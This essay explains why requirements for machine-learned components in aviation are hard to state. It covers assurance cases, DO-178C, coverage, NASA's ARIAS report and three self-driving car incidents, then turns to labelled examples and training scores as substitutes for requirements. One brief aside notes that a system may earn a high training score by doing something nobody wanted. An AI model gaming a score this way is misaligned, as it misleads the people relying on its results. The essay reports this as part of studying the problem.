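# Assurance arguments for increasingly autonomous systems: why requirements for learned behaviour are hard to state

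## Assurance, requirements and learned components: the background

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that provides good reasons to believe a system will not cause harm. Aviation regulators require it before a new airliner may carry passengers. For the software on board, they rely mainly on an approach in which developers write down what the software must do, then show stage by stage that the finished program does exactly that. Machine learning is poorly suited to this approach. Engineers train the software on examples, often because nobody knows how to write down the behaviour they want. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by the aerospace company Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, examines what this means for cockpit automation that would take over part of a pilot's job.

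### What assurance is for

Test flying alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough, because the permitted failure rate is too low to measure in the hours available. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, sets out the US rule that a failure that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so improbable that nobody expects it even once in the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. Rushby's lecture slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, put that combined life at about a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can test for perhaps a hundred thousand. If all those hours pass without a failure, then on that evidence alone the chance of another hundred thousand hours without one is about one half, and the chance of a billion is negligible.

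So the confidence has to come from somewhere else, namely from grounds for thinking that the software contains no faults at all. Write *p* for the probability that it is fault-free, and *q* for the chance that it fails in any given hour if it is not. The probability of getting through *n* hours without a failure is then

*P*(*n*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the hours pile up, while the first stays put. Imagine a fault that causes a failure once in ten million hours. A hundred thousand hours of testing have about a one per cent chance of exposing it, and the fleet would then run into it about a hundred times. Against a fault like that only *p* helps, and *p* comes from close scrutiny of the requirements, the design, the code and the records of how people produced them. (It does not settle everything. If *p* is 0.9 for each of ten aircraft types, one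 of the ten probably has a fault, so Rushby also wants support for the second term from flight tests and early service.)

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do or must never do, which gives people scrutinising the system something to measure it against. An invented requirement for a landing-gear warning might read, "A horn shall sound whenever the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and its landing gear is not locked down." One engineer can build this and another can test it at 499 feet and at 501. Showing that the horn behaves as stated is called *verification*.

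The requirement is wrong, however. Pilots retract the gear seconds after take-off, well below 500 feet, so a horn verified to meet the requirement would sound on every departure. Finding such errors is the purpose of *validation*, which means showing that the stated requirements capture the desired behaviour. Adding "and descending" fixes the take-off case, but somebody still has to remember that a crew about to ditch in the sea wants the gear up. Verification compares a stated requirement with a program, both of which engineers can inspect, whereas validation compares the requirement with what people want, some of which goes unstated until an unusual case reveals it.

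An *assurance case* lays out the reasons for trusting a system as an explicit argument. At the top stands a claim, usually about safety. Subclaims support it, and at the bottom lies evidence: test results, review records, proofs. For the horn, a very small case might run like this:

- Claim: the gear warning is safe to use.
  - Subclaim: the requirement captures when a crew needs the warning. Evidence: reviews by pilots, and simulator sessions covering take-offs, landings and ditchings.
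  - Subclaim: the software on the aircraft meets the requirement.
    - Subclaim: testers have tested the software adequately. Evidence: the test results, and an account of how the testers chose the tests and how much of the code the tests exercised.
    - Subclaim: the software on the aircraft is the software they tested. Evidence: version records.

The lower half adapts an example from Alves and colleagues. Each step also needs a stated reason why the items beneath it are enough. For example, without the version records, flawless test results would not be evidence about the aircraft on the runway. Real cases are huge, since testing alone can require dozens of items of evidence, and specialists still disagree about how strong each step has to be.

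### From system function to tested code

Most airborne software reaches certification by a different route, in which developers follow published guidelines. ARP4754, from the standards body SAE, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. The current revision, *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), includes practices for validating requirements and for verifying that the design implements them. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted the previous revision as a development method in *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011). For software, SAE refers developers to DO-178C, which a joint committee of American and European industry volunteers completed in 2011.

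DO-178C contains 71 objectives for the most critical software. The number that apply to a program depends on its software level, which reflects the worst possible outcome if the program malfunctioned. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level D is for software that could cause only a minor failure condition. Level E has no objectives.

The process begins with a *system function*, such as warning the crew before they land with the wheels up. Safety analysts work out what could happen if the function failed or activated at the wrong time, and they assign the software level accordingly. They and the system designers then write system requirements and allocate some of them to software. Under ARP4754 and its companion on safety assessment, the analysts have to establish that the function will be safe *if* the software meets the system requirements allocated to it.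 Those requirements therefore have to cover everything about the software's behaviour that safety depends on.

Software developers next restate the system requirements as *high-level requirements*, in terms a program can act on. Here, the program must switch the horn on when the radio altimeter reads below 500 feet, the vertical speed is negative, and any leg of the gear has shown no "down and locked" signal for half a second. Reviewers check that the high-level requirements cover all the system requirements and add nothing they don't call for. They also check that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and, from Level C upwards, verifiable.

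The *design* adds a software architecture and, again from Level C upwards, low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. At this stage designers run into questions that the higher-level requirements don't answer, such as what the program should do if the altimeter signal is invalid. They might decide that it should treat the aircraft as low. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, and developers must send it back to the safety analysts, because a software choice that looks sensible can create a hazard elsewhere in the aircraft.

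Programmers then write the *code*, and reviewers trace it back to the low-level requirements. Testers derive their *tests* from the requirements, not the code, so that a programmer's misreading does not carry over into the tests. Each test's expected result also comes from the requirements. For example, the horn must sound when the aircraft is descending at 499 feet with one leg unlocked. Other tests use abnormal inputs, and some run on the target computer.

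*Structural coverage* comes last and measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose the main part of the horn program is a single decision to sound the horn if the aircraft is low *and* descending *and* the gear is not locked. Four tests are of interest.

| Low | Descending | Gear not locked | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | horn on |
| no | yes | yes | horn off |
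| yes | no | yes | horn off |
| yes | yes | no | horn off |

The top row alone executes every statement, as Level C requires. Adding any other row makes the decision come out both true and false, as Level B requires. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which NASA's guide *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* explains. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes all four rows. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision of the same kind with ten conditions would need 11 tests for modified condition/decision coverage, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

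Coverage measures how complete the tests are and, indirectly, how complete the requirements are. If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### The argument nobody wrote down

A developer who completes all this has good evidence that the software is *correct*, meaning that it matches its requirements. DO-178C contains very little on why matching the requirements should also make the software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, a study for the FAA, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) rebuilt the guidance as an explicit assurance case, using its own wording where they could and guessing as little as possible.

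They found that the main argument substitutes correctness for safety, and that this substitution holds only if a separate safety process has already captured everything needed for safety in the requirements. Otherwise, developers can follow DO-178C faithfully and still end up correctly implementing bad requirements. Rushby's 2015 summary of the accident record fits this analysis. He knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, but he knew of some that they had traced to faulty requirements for systems built in software.

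Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasons that connect the objectives to one another, but found few. For example, neither the guidance nor its companion volume explains why it is enough, at Level D, to show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced. The two researchers had to fill the gap with a placeholder to the effect that showing these things is sufficient. Further searching would probably not have helped, because the members of the committee that wrote DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but had agreed on little about why.

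Rushby calls airliners extraordinarily safe and existing practice undeniably effective, but he complains that nobody really knows *why* it is effective. This is tolerable as long as new software resembles old software, but it becomes awkward when a developer wants to do something different. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the applicant supplies a rationale showing that they meet the system safety objectives, but the applicant has no official rationale for the standard methods with which to compare it. The 2011 revision names an assurance case as one way to present such a rationale.

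British nuclear engineers had faced a similar problem in the late 1970s. Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative safety documents of the time. So they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals, and today's assurance cases developed from that approach.

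### Components fitted to data

Engineers make a learned component by fitting its behaviour to data, or to a score for good performance, instead of programming it from requirements. The component is usually a neural network, which is built from simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit outputs the sum if it is above zero and outputs zero otherwise. For example, with inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 0.2, so the unit outputs 0.2. If the first weight were 1, the sum would be −0.3 and the output would be zero. A network for spotting runways in camera images would take in the brightness of every pixel, pass the numbers through many layers of units, and output a single number that its designers read as "runway" or "no runway".

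The weights determine all of the network's behaviour. There may be millions of them, and no person picks their values. Engineers collect a *training set*, in this case thousands of images that people have labelled as showing a runway or not. A training program repeatedly runs the network on the images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The number 500 in the horn program comes from a requirement, whereas a weight of 0.0317 is in the runway network because that value made the error smaller at some point in training.

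After training, developers can freeze the weights before release or let them keep changing in service. If the weights are frozen, every aircraft carries the same component that the testers examined, and the same image will normally give the same answer next year as it did in the laboratory. In the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a US expert committee classed systems that keep learning from experience as *adaptive*, meaning that their response to a given input varies over time and, "presumably", improves. The committee distinguished this from nondeterminism, where a system may respond differently to identical inputs whether or not it has learned anything.

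Continued learning undermines the evidence that developers collected before release. Alves and colleagues point out that a software change in the field usually means validating the whole modified system again, which is not feasible with current methods every time a vehicle learns something small. Aviation was wary of self-adjusting systems well before neural networks. The control laws that move an airliner's ailerons have to change between slow flight in dense air at take-off and fast flight in thin air at cruise. A single adaptive law could handle the whole range, but regulators consider adaptive laws too unpredictable, so engineers certify as many as 30 separate laws, with complicated rules for switching between them. The concern has some precedent, as adaptive control played a part in the fatal crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes after a control surface had lost most of its effect.

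Frozen components avoid that difficulty and are a much easier case, but the standards did not provide for them either. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) summarised two days of discussion among industry, university and government specialists. It listed learning, whether in operation or beforehand, among the things that certification standards did not adequately address.

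### Increasingly autonomous aircraft and the ARIAS project

The term "increasingly autonomous" comes from the same 2014 National Research Council study. NASA had requested the study, as the study committee's co-chair, Lauber (2015), told the science committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of John K. Lauber*. The study committee wanted a label for everything between today's autopilots and an aircraft that could fly in civil airspace with no pilot. It had tried to separate "automated" from "autonomous" and concluded that no single characteristic distinguishes them. In its comparison, advanced automation and advanced autonomy both usually react fast and take over tedious work. But the committee's entry for whether experience, rather than design, determines behaviour was "never" for automation and "usually" for autonomy.

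An increasingly autonomous (IA) system need not contain a learned component, though many proposed ones do. Alves and colleagues use the term for everything from extra automation that engineers develop from ordinary requirements to systems built on machine learning. They suspected that the most plausible candidates would come from the conservative end of this range. The National Research Council committee judged existing methods of verification and validation insufficient for advanced IA systems.

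NASA followed this up by funding the Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (ARIAS) project. Its final report, by five Honeywell authors and Rushby of SRI, appeared in May 2018. The project's four tasks were to identify the safety requirements that arise when an IA system reduces, changes or eliminates a human's role; the changes this would force in safety assurance methods; the changes to system architecture that would keep the aircraft at least as safe as before; and the new means of verification and validation that IA systems, particularly those based on machine learning, would need.

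All four tasks share one scenario. An airliner today has a *pilot flying*, who controls the aircraft, and a *pilot monitoring*, who watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists. The two can swap roles at any time. ARIAS considered what would happen if an IA system replaced one of them. Rushby's slides describe a modest version, in which one pilot sleeps during a long flight while the other flies with help from "the box". Even this version is demanding. A main reason for having two people in the cockpit, possibly *the* reason according to Alves and colleagues, is that each can give the other a second opinion. A replacement would have to be able to tell a captain that they are wrong and explain why.

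The authors group the difficulties under four headings:

- Integration: present-day automation performs separate, well-defined jobs which the human pilots combine into a flight, and an IA system would have to do much of the combining.
- Crew teamwork: the system would have to share tasks, explain itself and sometimes persuade, including in an emergency when the human has fixed on a mistaken idea of what is going on.
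- Never giving up: an autopilot can disconnect when its sensors disagree and leave the problem to the crew, but with a single busy pilot on board an IA system may have to keep flying in conditions for which nobody could certify it.
- Unconventional implementations: a learned component is opaque to ordinary inspection, and in place of a conventional requirement it typically has only a training set.

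The last of these weakens the chain from system function to coverage the most, because every link in that chain refers back to a requirement. Devesh Bhatt of Honeywell, later an ARIAS author, told the NASA workshop in January 2016 that he wanted automation that could work as a colleague and make single-pilot flight possible. But he said all verification still has to be done against requirements, so somebody would have to come up with good ones for autonomy.

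## Why the intended behaviour of a learned component is hard to write down

Writing good requirements for autonomy means turning what people want into a document that engineers can check a system against. Definitions that the FAA and NASA helped to develop for a broader purpose are useful for understanding this step. They come from a working group convened by the FAA, which wanted to reduce the existing objectives for airborne software, hardware and systems to a handful that would also suit technology the old standards were not written for, and which arrived at three *Overarching Properties*.

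### Desired, defined and learned behaviour

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set out the definitions, which depend on two terms. The *desired behaviour* consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from the safety assessment and from regulations. The *defined intended behaviour* is the written record of it. The working group avoided the word "requirement" on purpose, because people who already have their own idea of what a requirement is tend to ignore the definition they are given. The properties are then:

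- *Intent*: the record captures the desired behaviour correctly and completely.
- *Correctness*: the finished product matches the record under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The landing-gear horn that sounds on every take-off fails on intent. If it also sounded at 600 feet, it would fail on correctness. If a forgotten test routine could silence it in flight, it would fail on innocuity.

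A component's *learned behaviour* is whatever its trained weights make it output for each possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Programmers work from a written record of what the software should do, but the makers of a runway detector go from a goal (find the runway) to labelled images to weights, and may never write such a record. Reviewers then have no document to compare with the goal when judging intent, or with the weights when judging correctness.

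The Overarching Properties do not fill this gap, because they can only be applied once the intended behaviour has been defined. Applicants may also assume, without justification, that stakeholders know enough to express what they want. That assumption is reasonable for a horn, but whether it holds is most of what is in dispute for the kind of job people give to machine learning.

Trials on learned components have run into this difficulty. In one case study that Daw and Holloway list, a neural network monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery. The assessors could establish that the monitor would do no harm (innocuity), but they could not fully establish that it did its job (intent and correctness) because of doubts about whether the data were representative.

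### Four ways a requirement can fail

"Nobody can specify this" may mean several things, and they call for different remedies. A requirement can be:

- *missing*, when nobody wrote it although somebody could have;
- *unwritable*, when nobody knows how to state it, as with a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a runway;
- *uncheckable*, when somebody has stated it but nobody can establish that the system meets it, as with "the detector shall find the runway in every image in which a competent pilot would";
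- *wrong*, when it is clear and checkable but does not capture what people want, like the first version of the horn requirement.

The pilot example is uncheckable because a tester can show a pilot any one image, or ten thousand of them, but never all of them. (A score used in training can be wrong just as a requirement can, and a system may then earn a high score by doing something nobody wanted.)

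Missing and wrong requirements have always troubled ordinary software. Machine learning mainly adds requirements that can't be written down, and when someone tries to write one anyway, the result often can't be checked.

### The argument in five premises

Alves and colleagues do not set out the whole argument in one place, but passages across their report fit together like this:

1. Developers choose machine learning mainly for behaviour that they cannot program explicitly.
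2. What they have instead of a requirement is a set of examples.
3. The people who might state the requirement for a cockpit system are pilots, and much of what pilots know is tacit.
4. Nobody can list everything in the environment that the component may encounter.
5. A learned component has no clean internal interfaces to which anyone could attach smaller requirements.

Each premise rules out one possible source of a complete requirement: the developers, the data, the experts, an exhaustive list of situations, or a breakdown into manageable parts. If all five hold, the certification route described earlier lacks the requirement it has to start from, but some of the premises are weaker than others.

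#### Learning where programming fails

Engineers use labelled examples to train a component to tell a runway from a motorway because they cannot write down how to do it. Alves and colleagues call this arguably the most important reason for using machine learning. A working group of the engineering society IEEE similarly explains in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that autonomous systems in general are needed where there are too many variations for anyone to program a response to each.

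The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network is one exception. Engineers trained it to imitate an existing table of advice, so they could check it against that table. Alves and colleagues call this case rare.

A learned function can have a clear requirement. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE engineers which the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, describes a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Its neural network must compute the angle between the centreline of the aircraft and that of the runway, which can be defined explicitly.

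However, this requirement relates the network's output to the world, and the network receives only pixels. Nobody has written a rule for computing the angle from the pixels. To check an output, a tester needs to know the true angle from another source. A flight simulator provides it for simulated images, but there may be no such source for a new image from a real runway.

The requirement also gives no tolerance. No network of this kind is exact every time, so a usable requirement would have to state how large an error is acceptable and how often the error may exceed that limit. Paul and colleagues list the second of these, quantifying a learned model's failure probability, among the problems still to be solved. They also report that the error depends on lighting. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error score of about 3 on other afternoon images and about 69 on night images.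 Training on all lighting conditions reduced the night score to about 16, still several times the daytime figure.

So stating the output clearly makes the requirement possible to write down, but not to verify. This is progress, because testers can at least collect evidence about whether the component meets it.

#### Examples in place of a rule

A training example specifies the wanted output for one input, while a requirement specifies it for a whole class of inputs, including ones nobody thought of. For example, a requirement that applies "below 500 feet" covers 499 feet, 317 feet and 12.5 feet. The runway-alignment network had 179,327 training images, each shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Even if each of the 128 pixels could take only ten levels of brightness, there would be 10¹²⁸ possible images. Nearly all of them are noise, but the ones that could plausibly come from a camera on a runway still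 vastly outnumber the training images. Many different sets of weights would fit the training images about equally well but produce different outputs for other images.

Alves and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that switch from "stop sign" to "birdcage" after a change to a few pixels that a person would not notice. This switch need not contradict any training example, but it does contradict the intended behaviour, which nobody had written down.

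Conventional tests are also examples, but their expected results come from the requirements, so a failed test exposes a disagreement between the requirements and the software, which people produced separately. Developers usually test a network, however, on examples held back from the collection that supplied its training set. If that collection contains no flooded runways, neither the training nor the test will reveal the omission.

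Another response is to write requirements for the data. At the lowest level of their hierarchy, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions. This gives reviewers something to inspect, but the requirement covers only known variations. A variation that nobody knew about can affect the output just as badly, and leaving it out of the data would not breach the requirement.

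#### What pilots know but have not written down

Alves and colleagues asked pilots about their tasks in the cockpit and tried to turn the answers into requirements. Pilots draw on procedures and formal training, but also on flying hours, experience of emergencies and common sense. For example, a steady loss of airspeed can indicate ice on the wings. The amount of loss that should worry the crew depends on the type and size of the aircraft, and a pilot experienced with that type is likely to notice sooner than a novice.

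The requirements from this exercise are good evidence of the difficulty. One defines a landing approach as stable when the aircraft is set up for landing, its speed is between the reference speed and 20 knots above it, and it is sinking at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, but the list of conditions ends in an ellipsis. Another requires the system to deploy the speed brakes when the flying pilot has confirmed and "the conditions to deploy speed brakes are true", but does not give those conditions. Both requirements leave undefined the part that needs a pilot's judgement, even though they look testable.

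Intended behaviour is even harder to write down for emergencies. US flight rules allow the pilot in command to deviate from the rules when an in-flight emergency requires immediate action. Pilots can apply this rule because they can use their judgement. As a requirement for a machine, it would suspend other requirements without specifying exactly when.

Still, some tacit knowledge can be expressed, and sometimes it is unwritten only because nobody has asked for it patiently enough, or at all. Alves and colleagues think that procedures and training material already contain the requirements for most flight-control tasks, and that the poorly defined part is behaviour in abnormal situations. They expect a full set of requirements for a real system to take far more work, but they do not call it unachievable. Much of the cockpit problem may therefore be missing requirements that can be gathered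 with funding and interviews.

The claim that intended behaviour is hard to write down is more convincing for perception. The rules for flying by sight are mostly numbers, such as three miles of visibility and set distances from cloud, but to apply them a system has to recognise a cloud and estimate its distance. Pilots do this all the time, yet none of them can explain how they do it in terms of the light reaching their eyes.

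#### An environment nobody can list

To verify a system against its surroundings, engineers first have to describe those surroundings. Alves and colleagues expect a combinatorial explosion. Just 30 features, each present or absent (rain, low sun, a vehicle on the runway, fresh paint and so on), give 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Engineers also have to exclude impossible combinations, or their tools will keep reporting violations in them. If a person shares control, the description must also cover that person's behaviour. Paul and colleagues expect the operating conditions of a learned component to be unbounded for most practical purposes, and they concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that anyone has found every way it can fail.

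But the horn operates in the same unbounded world, and nobody asks its designers to list everything in that world, because the horn program reads only height, vertical speed and the state of the gear. Its designers decided that nothing else matters, and reviewers can dispute that decision. A camera network receives everything in view. Shadows, puddles and skid marks can all change its output, and whether they do depends on training rather than on a documented decision. The premise is therefore strong for cameras and other rich sensors, but much weaker for a learned component with a handful of numerical inputs.

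#### No interfaces inside the network

Engineers make large systems manageable by giving each part a contract. The part *guarantees* something, provided that its surroundings meet an *assumption*. Suppose the radio altimeter guarantees G₁ (its reading is within ten feet) under assumption A₁ (the aircraft is below 2,500 feet), and the horn program guarantees G₂ (the horn sounds when it should) under assumption A₂ (the height reading is accurate enough). Then

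A₁ ⇒ G₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂ and A₂ ⇒ G₂, therefore A₁ ⇒ G₂

and nobody ever has to analyse altimeter and program together. Alves and colleagues explain that this *compositional verification* needs a precise description of each component, and that current ways of writing such descriptions are inadequate for components whose behaviour comes from thousands of parameters. For the runway network, A₁ would have to be something like "the image shows a runway in conditions resembling the training data", for which there is no agreed formal definition. G₁ would have to be an accuracy that the network always achieves, and there may be no useful figure for that.

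Intended behaviour is even harder to write down for the parts inside a network, because no designer gave the seventh unit in the second layer, for example, a job that a contract could describe. This caused Paul and colleagues trouble with innocuity. In an ordinary program, reviewers can find a routine that no requirement calls for, and then remove it or show that it is harmless. In a network, they cannot always identify the part that a requirement calls for, let alone the parts that no requirement calls for. The engineers worked around this by identifying ways in which the network might fail and covering each with a requirement, if necessary on a different component. For instance, they required the flight management system to announce a failure when its three camera channels disagree for ten cycles in a row.

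This workaround relies on the interface around the network as a whole, which does exist. Alves and colleagues accept that the avionic function containing a learned component should have detailed requirements, even if the component itself does not lend itself to them. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath start from the same lack of formal requirements for neural networks and develop compositional techniques for verifying the safety of the system around them. "Keep the aircraft on the runway" is a good requirement that testers can use, but showing that the whole system meets it still requires establishing how often the network is wrong, and by how much.

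### What code coverage measures in a neural network

Structural coverage, the last check in the conventional process, is easy to apply to a neural network, and almost useless. Stripped to essentials, the code that runs the hidden layers of a network is this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = sum of (weight × input)
        if total > 0:
            output = total
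        else:
            output = 0
```

The runway-alignment network has 128 inputs, three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 units, and two outputs. For each image, the code runs that "if" 32 times, once per hidden unit, to test whether the unit's total is positive. Normally some totals are positive and some negative, so one image executes every line and takes the decision both ways. Because the decision contains only one condition, this meets even the coverage that DO-178C requires for the most critical software.

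If all of the network's 2,256 weights were replaced with random numbers, the code would stay the same, because the program treats weights as data. One image would very probably still cover all of the code, but the output would be useless. Alves and colleagues conclude that full structural coverage may provide little evidence about whether what a network has learned is correct or complete. Certifying the software library that runs the network does not help establish this either.

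Testers could count something more relevant than lines, such as which units are switched on. A network with 32 hidden units has up to 2³² on-off patterns, about 4.3 billion, and the outputs follow a different formula within each one. Trying every pattern would be a much more thorough test, but the results would be hard to use. A branch of the horn program that no test reaches points to a mistake somewhere, but reviewers cannot infer a mistake from an on-off pattern that no test produces, because no requirement mentions any pattern.

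### Bad requirements for ordinary software

Programmers have never had complete requirements either, and in aviation the serious software-related incidents that Rushby knew of came from faulty requirements, not faulty code. Even a simple rule can be written down wrongly as a requirement. In the airspace around many busy US airports, aircraft flying by sight must stay at least 500 feet below any cloud and at least 1,000 feet above it. Alves and colleagues, specialists working from the official table, wrote a version for an IA system that, read literally, swaps the two figures and uses "is" where the rule means "is at least".

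Programming exposes gaps in the requirements that training may leave unnoticed. A programmer who reaches a case that the requirements leave open has to decide what the code should do. Under DO-178C, that choice becomes a derived requirement, which the safety analysts review. The training program settles every open case as a by-product of fitting the examples, so nobody has to notice that the requirements left it open. Reviewers could also find the swapped cloud figures by reading the sentence, but they could not find a similar mistake by reading a set of weights.

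The sceptic is right that demanding *complete* requirements would rule out much existing software too. The five premises support the narrower claim that requirements for components that interpret rich sensor data or exercise human-like judgement will have large gaps, and that the usual ways of finding such gaps will not work.

### Three failures on the road

Official bodies have already examined accidents and violations involving self-driving cars. Each of the three cases below combines more than one kind of failure.

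On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. It tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. An NTSB report quoted in Fortune (2019) found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

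People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and the missing requirement, "expect pedestrians anywhere on the road", takes one line to write. But that line would not have been enough, because the software would still have needed to recognise a person with a bicycle at night, and nobody can write out a full rule for that. Another requirement was wrong. Once a crash had become unavoidable, the design ruled out emergency braking to reduce its force and relied instead on the human operator, who had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment was among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

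The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her 20 feet underneath it. The software had misclassified the accident as a side impact (Fortune, 2024).

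Cruise did have a requirement for what its cars should do after a collision, which it described in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door. But Cruise conceded in the filing that the software could also make the car pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", for example with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car.

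The Cruise accident was mainly a case of a wrong requirement, like the horn that sounded on take-off, although perception also failed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors found by the engineering consultancy Exponent: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. With correct inputs, the rule might have kept the car still. But it allowed the car to drive off on its best guess about a collision, and sensors and classifiers are least dependable during collisions. Someone had considered blocked traffic but not a person under the car. "After contact with a person, do not move until somebody has confirmed that nobody is under the car" would have been just as easy to write.

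The third case concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, and stopped school buses. Drivers must not pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. The rule is written down, it matches what people want, and a video recording is usually enough to tell whether a car has broken it. Waymo's cars still sometimes broke it, and in December 2025 the company issued a recall for a defect that could cause them to pass such a bus after slowing down or stopping.

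The remedy was a software update, which Waymo said it had completed on all affected cars in November 2025. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents had occurred after the completion date, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is somewhat reassuring, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation.

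The violations are failures of correctness, because the requirement was fine and the cars did not meet it. The case also shows that a clear rule can still be uncheckable before release. A tester can check any single encounter with a bus, but to be 95 per cent confident that a car fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a failure, and would have to start again after each update. NHTSA has not yet established why the violations continued. If it finds the update inadequate, the company will have declared a remedy complete without being able to tell that it did not work.

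### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation bodies now largely agree that the conventional approach does not fit. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on the subject. Its first major product, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), examines whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way developers typically build machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. Regulators rely heavily on documents from standards bodies, as the FAA does with ARP4754.

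The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) put the problem more directly in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific civil aviation authorities. It wrote that the behaviour of systems that learn from data "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements", as conventional development does. The paper still includes the definition of requirements in the evidence that developers should provide, alongside checks on the data and monitoring in service, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications along these lines. It expects developers to write down what they can and find other evidence for the rest, without lowering the level of safety.

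## Training examples, reward functions and written guidance as substitutes for requirements

When developers cannot state every requirement for a learned component, they can look for other evidence in whatever they trained it towards. This may be a set of labelled examples, a score to maximise or, for the language models behind today's chatbots, a long document in ordinary English about how the model should behave. To replace a requirement, it would have to cover situations nobody has tried, let testers judge whether the component passes or fails, and be linked to the hazards that safety analysts have identified.

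### Labelled examples

A labelled example makes it easy to check whether a network's output is correct. If an image is labelled as showing a runway, the network should report one. But examples, including those held back for testing, specify the correct output only for their own images.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently in use. They trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that the procedure starts from. The resulting models had nearly identical held-out scores but performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs unlike the training data. For example, detectors of a diabetic eye disease differed more from one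 another on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

A manufacturer that trained ten runway detectors this way could not use the held-out score to tell which one works best on wet tarmac at dusk. Its choice would be random in that respect, and so would the result each time it retrained the network. Stress tests help, but only for conditions that someone thought to test.

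A newer experiment found a similar pattern in conventional programs, where a full specification makes it easier to measure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave 30 programming tasks to AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise files. The tasks ranged from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers withheld a second set that combined the same features without adding requirements. The visible tests acted much like training examples, since the agent kept revising its program to fit them.

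All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models did worse. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. It had separate routines for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping routine could not find columns that a join had produced.

The natural remedy is to add examples, and Zhao and colleagues gave the agents visible tests that combined features. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on a compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

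#### Features that people do not use

Examples also leave open which features of an image a network relies on. A person recognises a stop sign by its shape, colour and lettering, but a network can use anything that correlates with the label in the training images, including patterns that people never notice.

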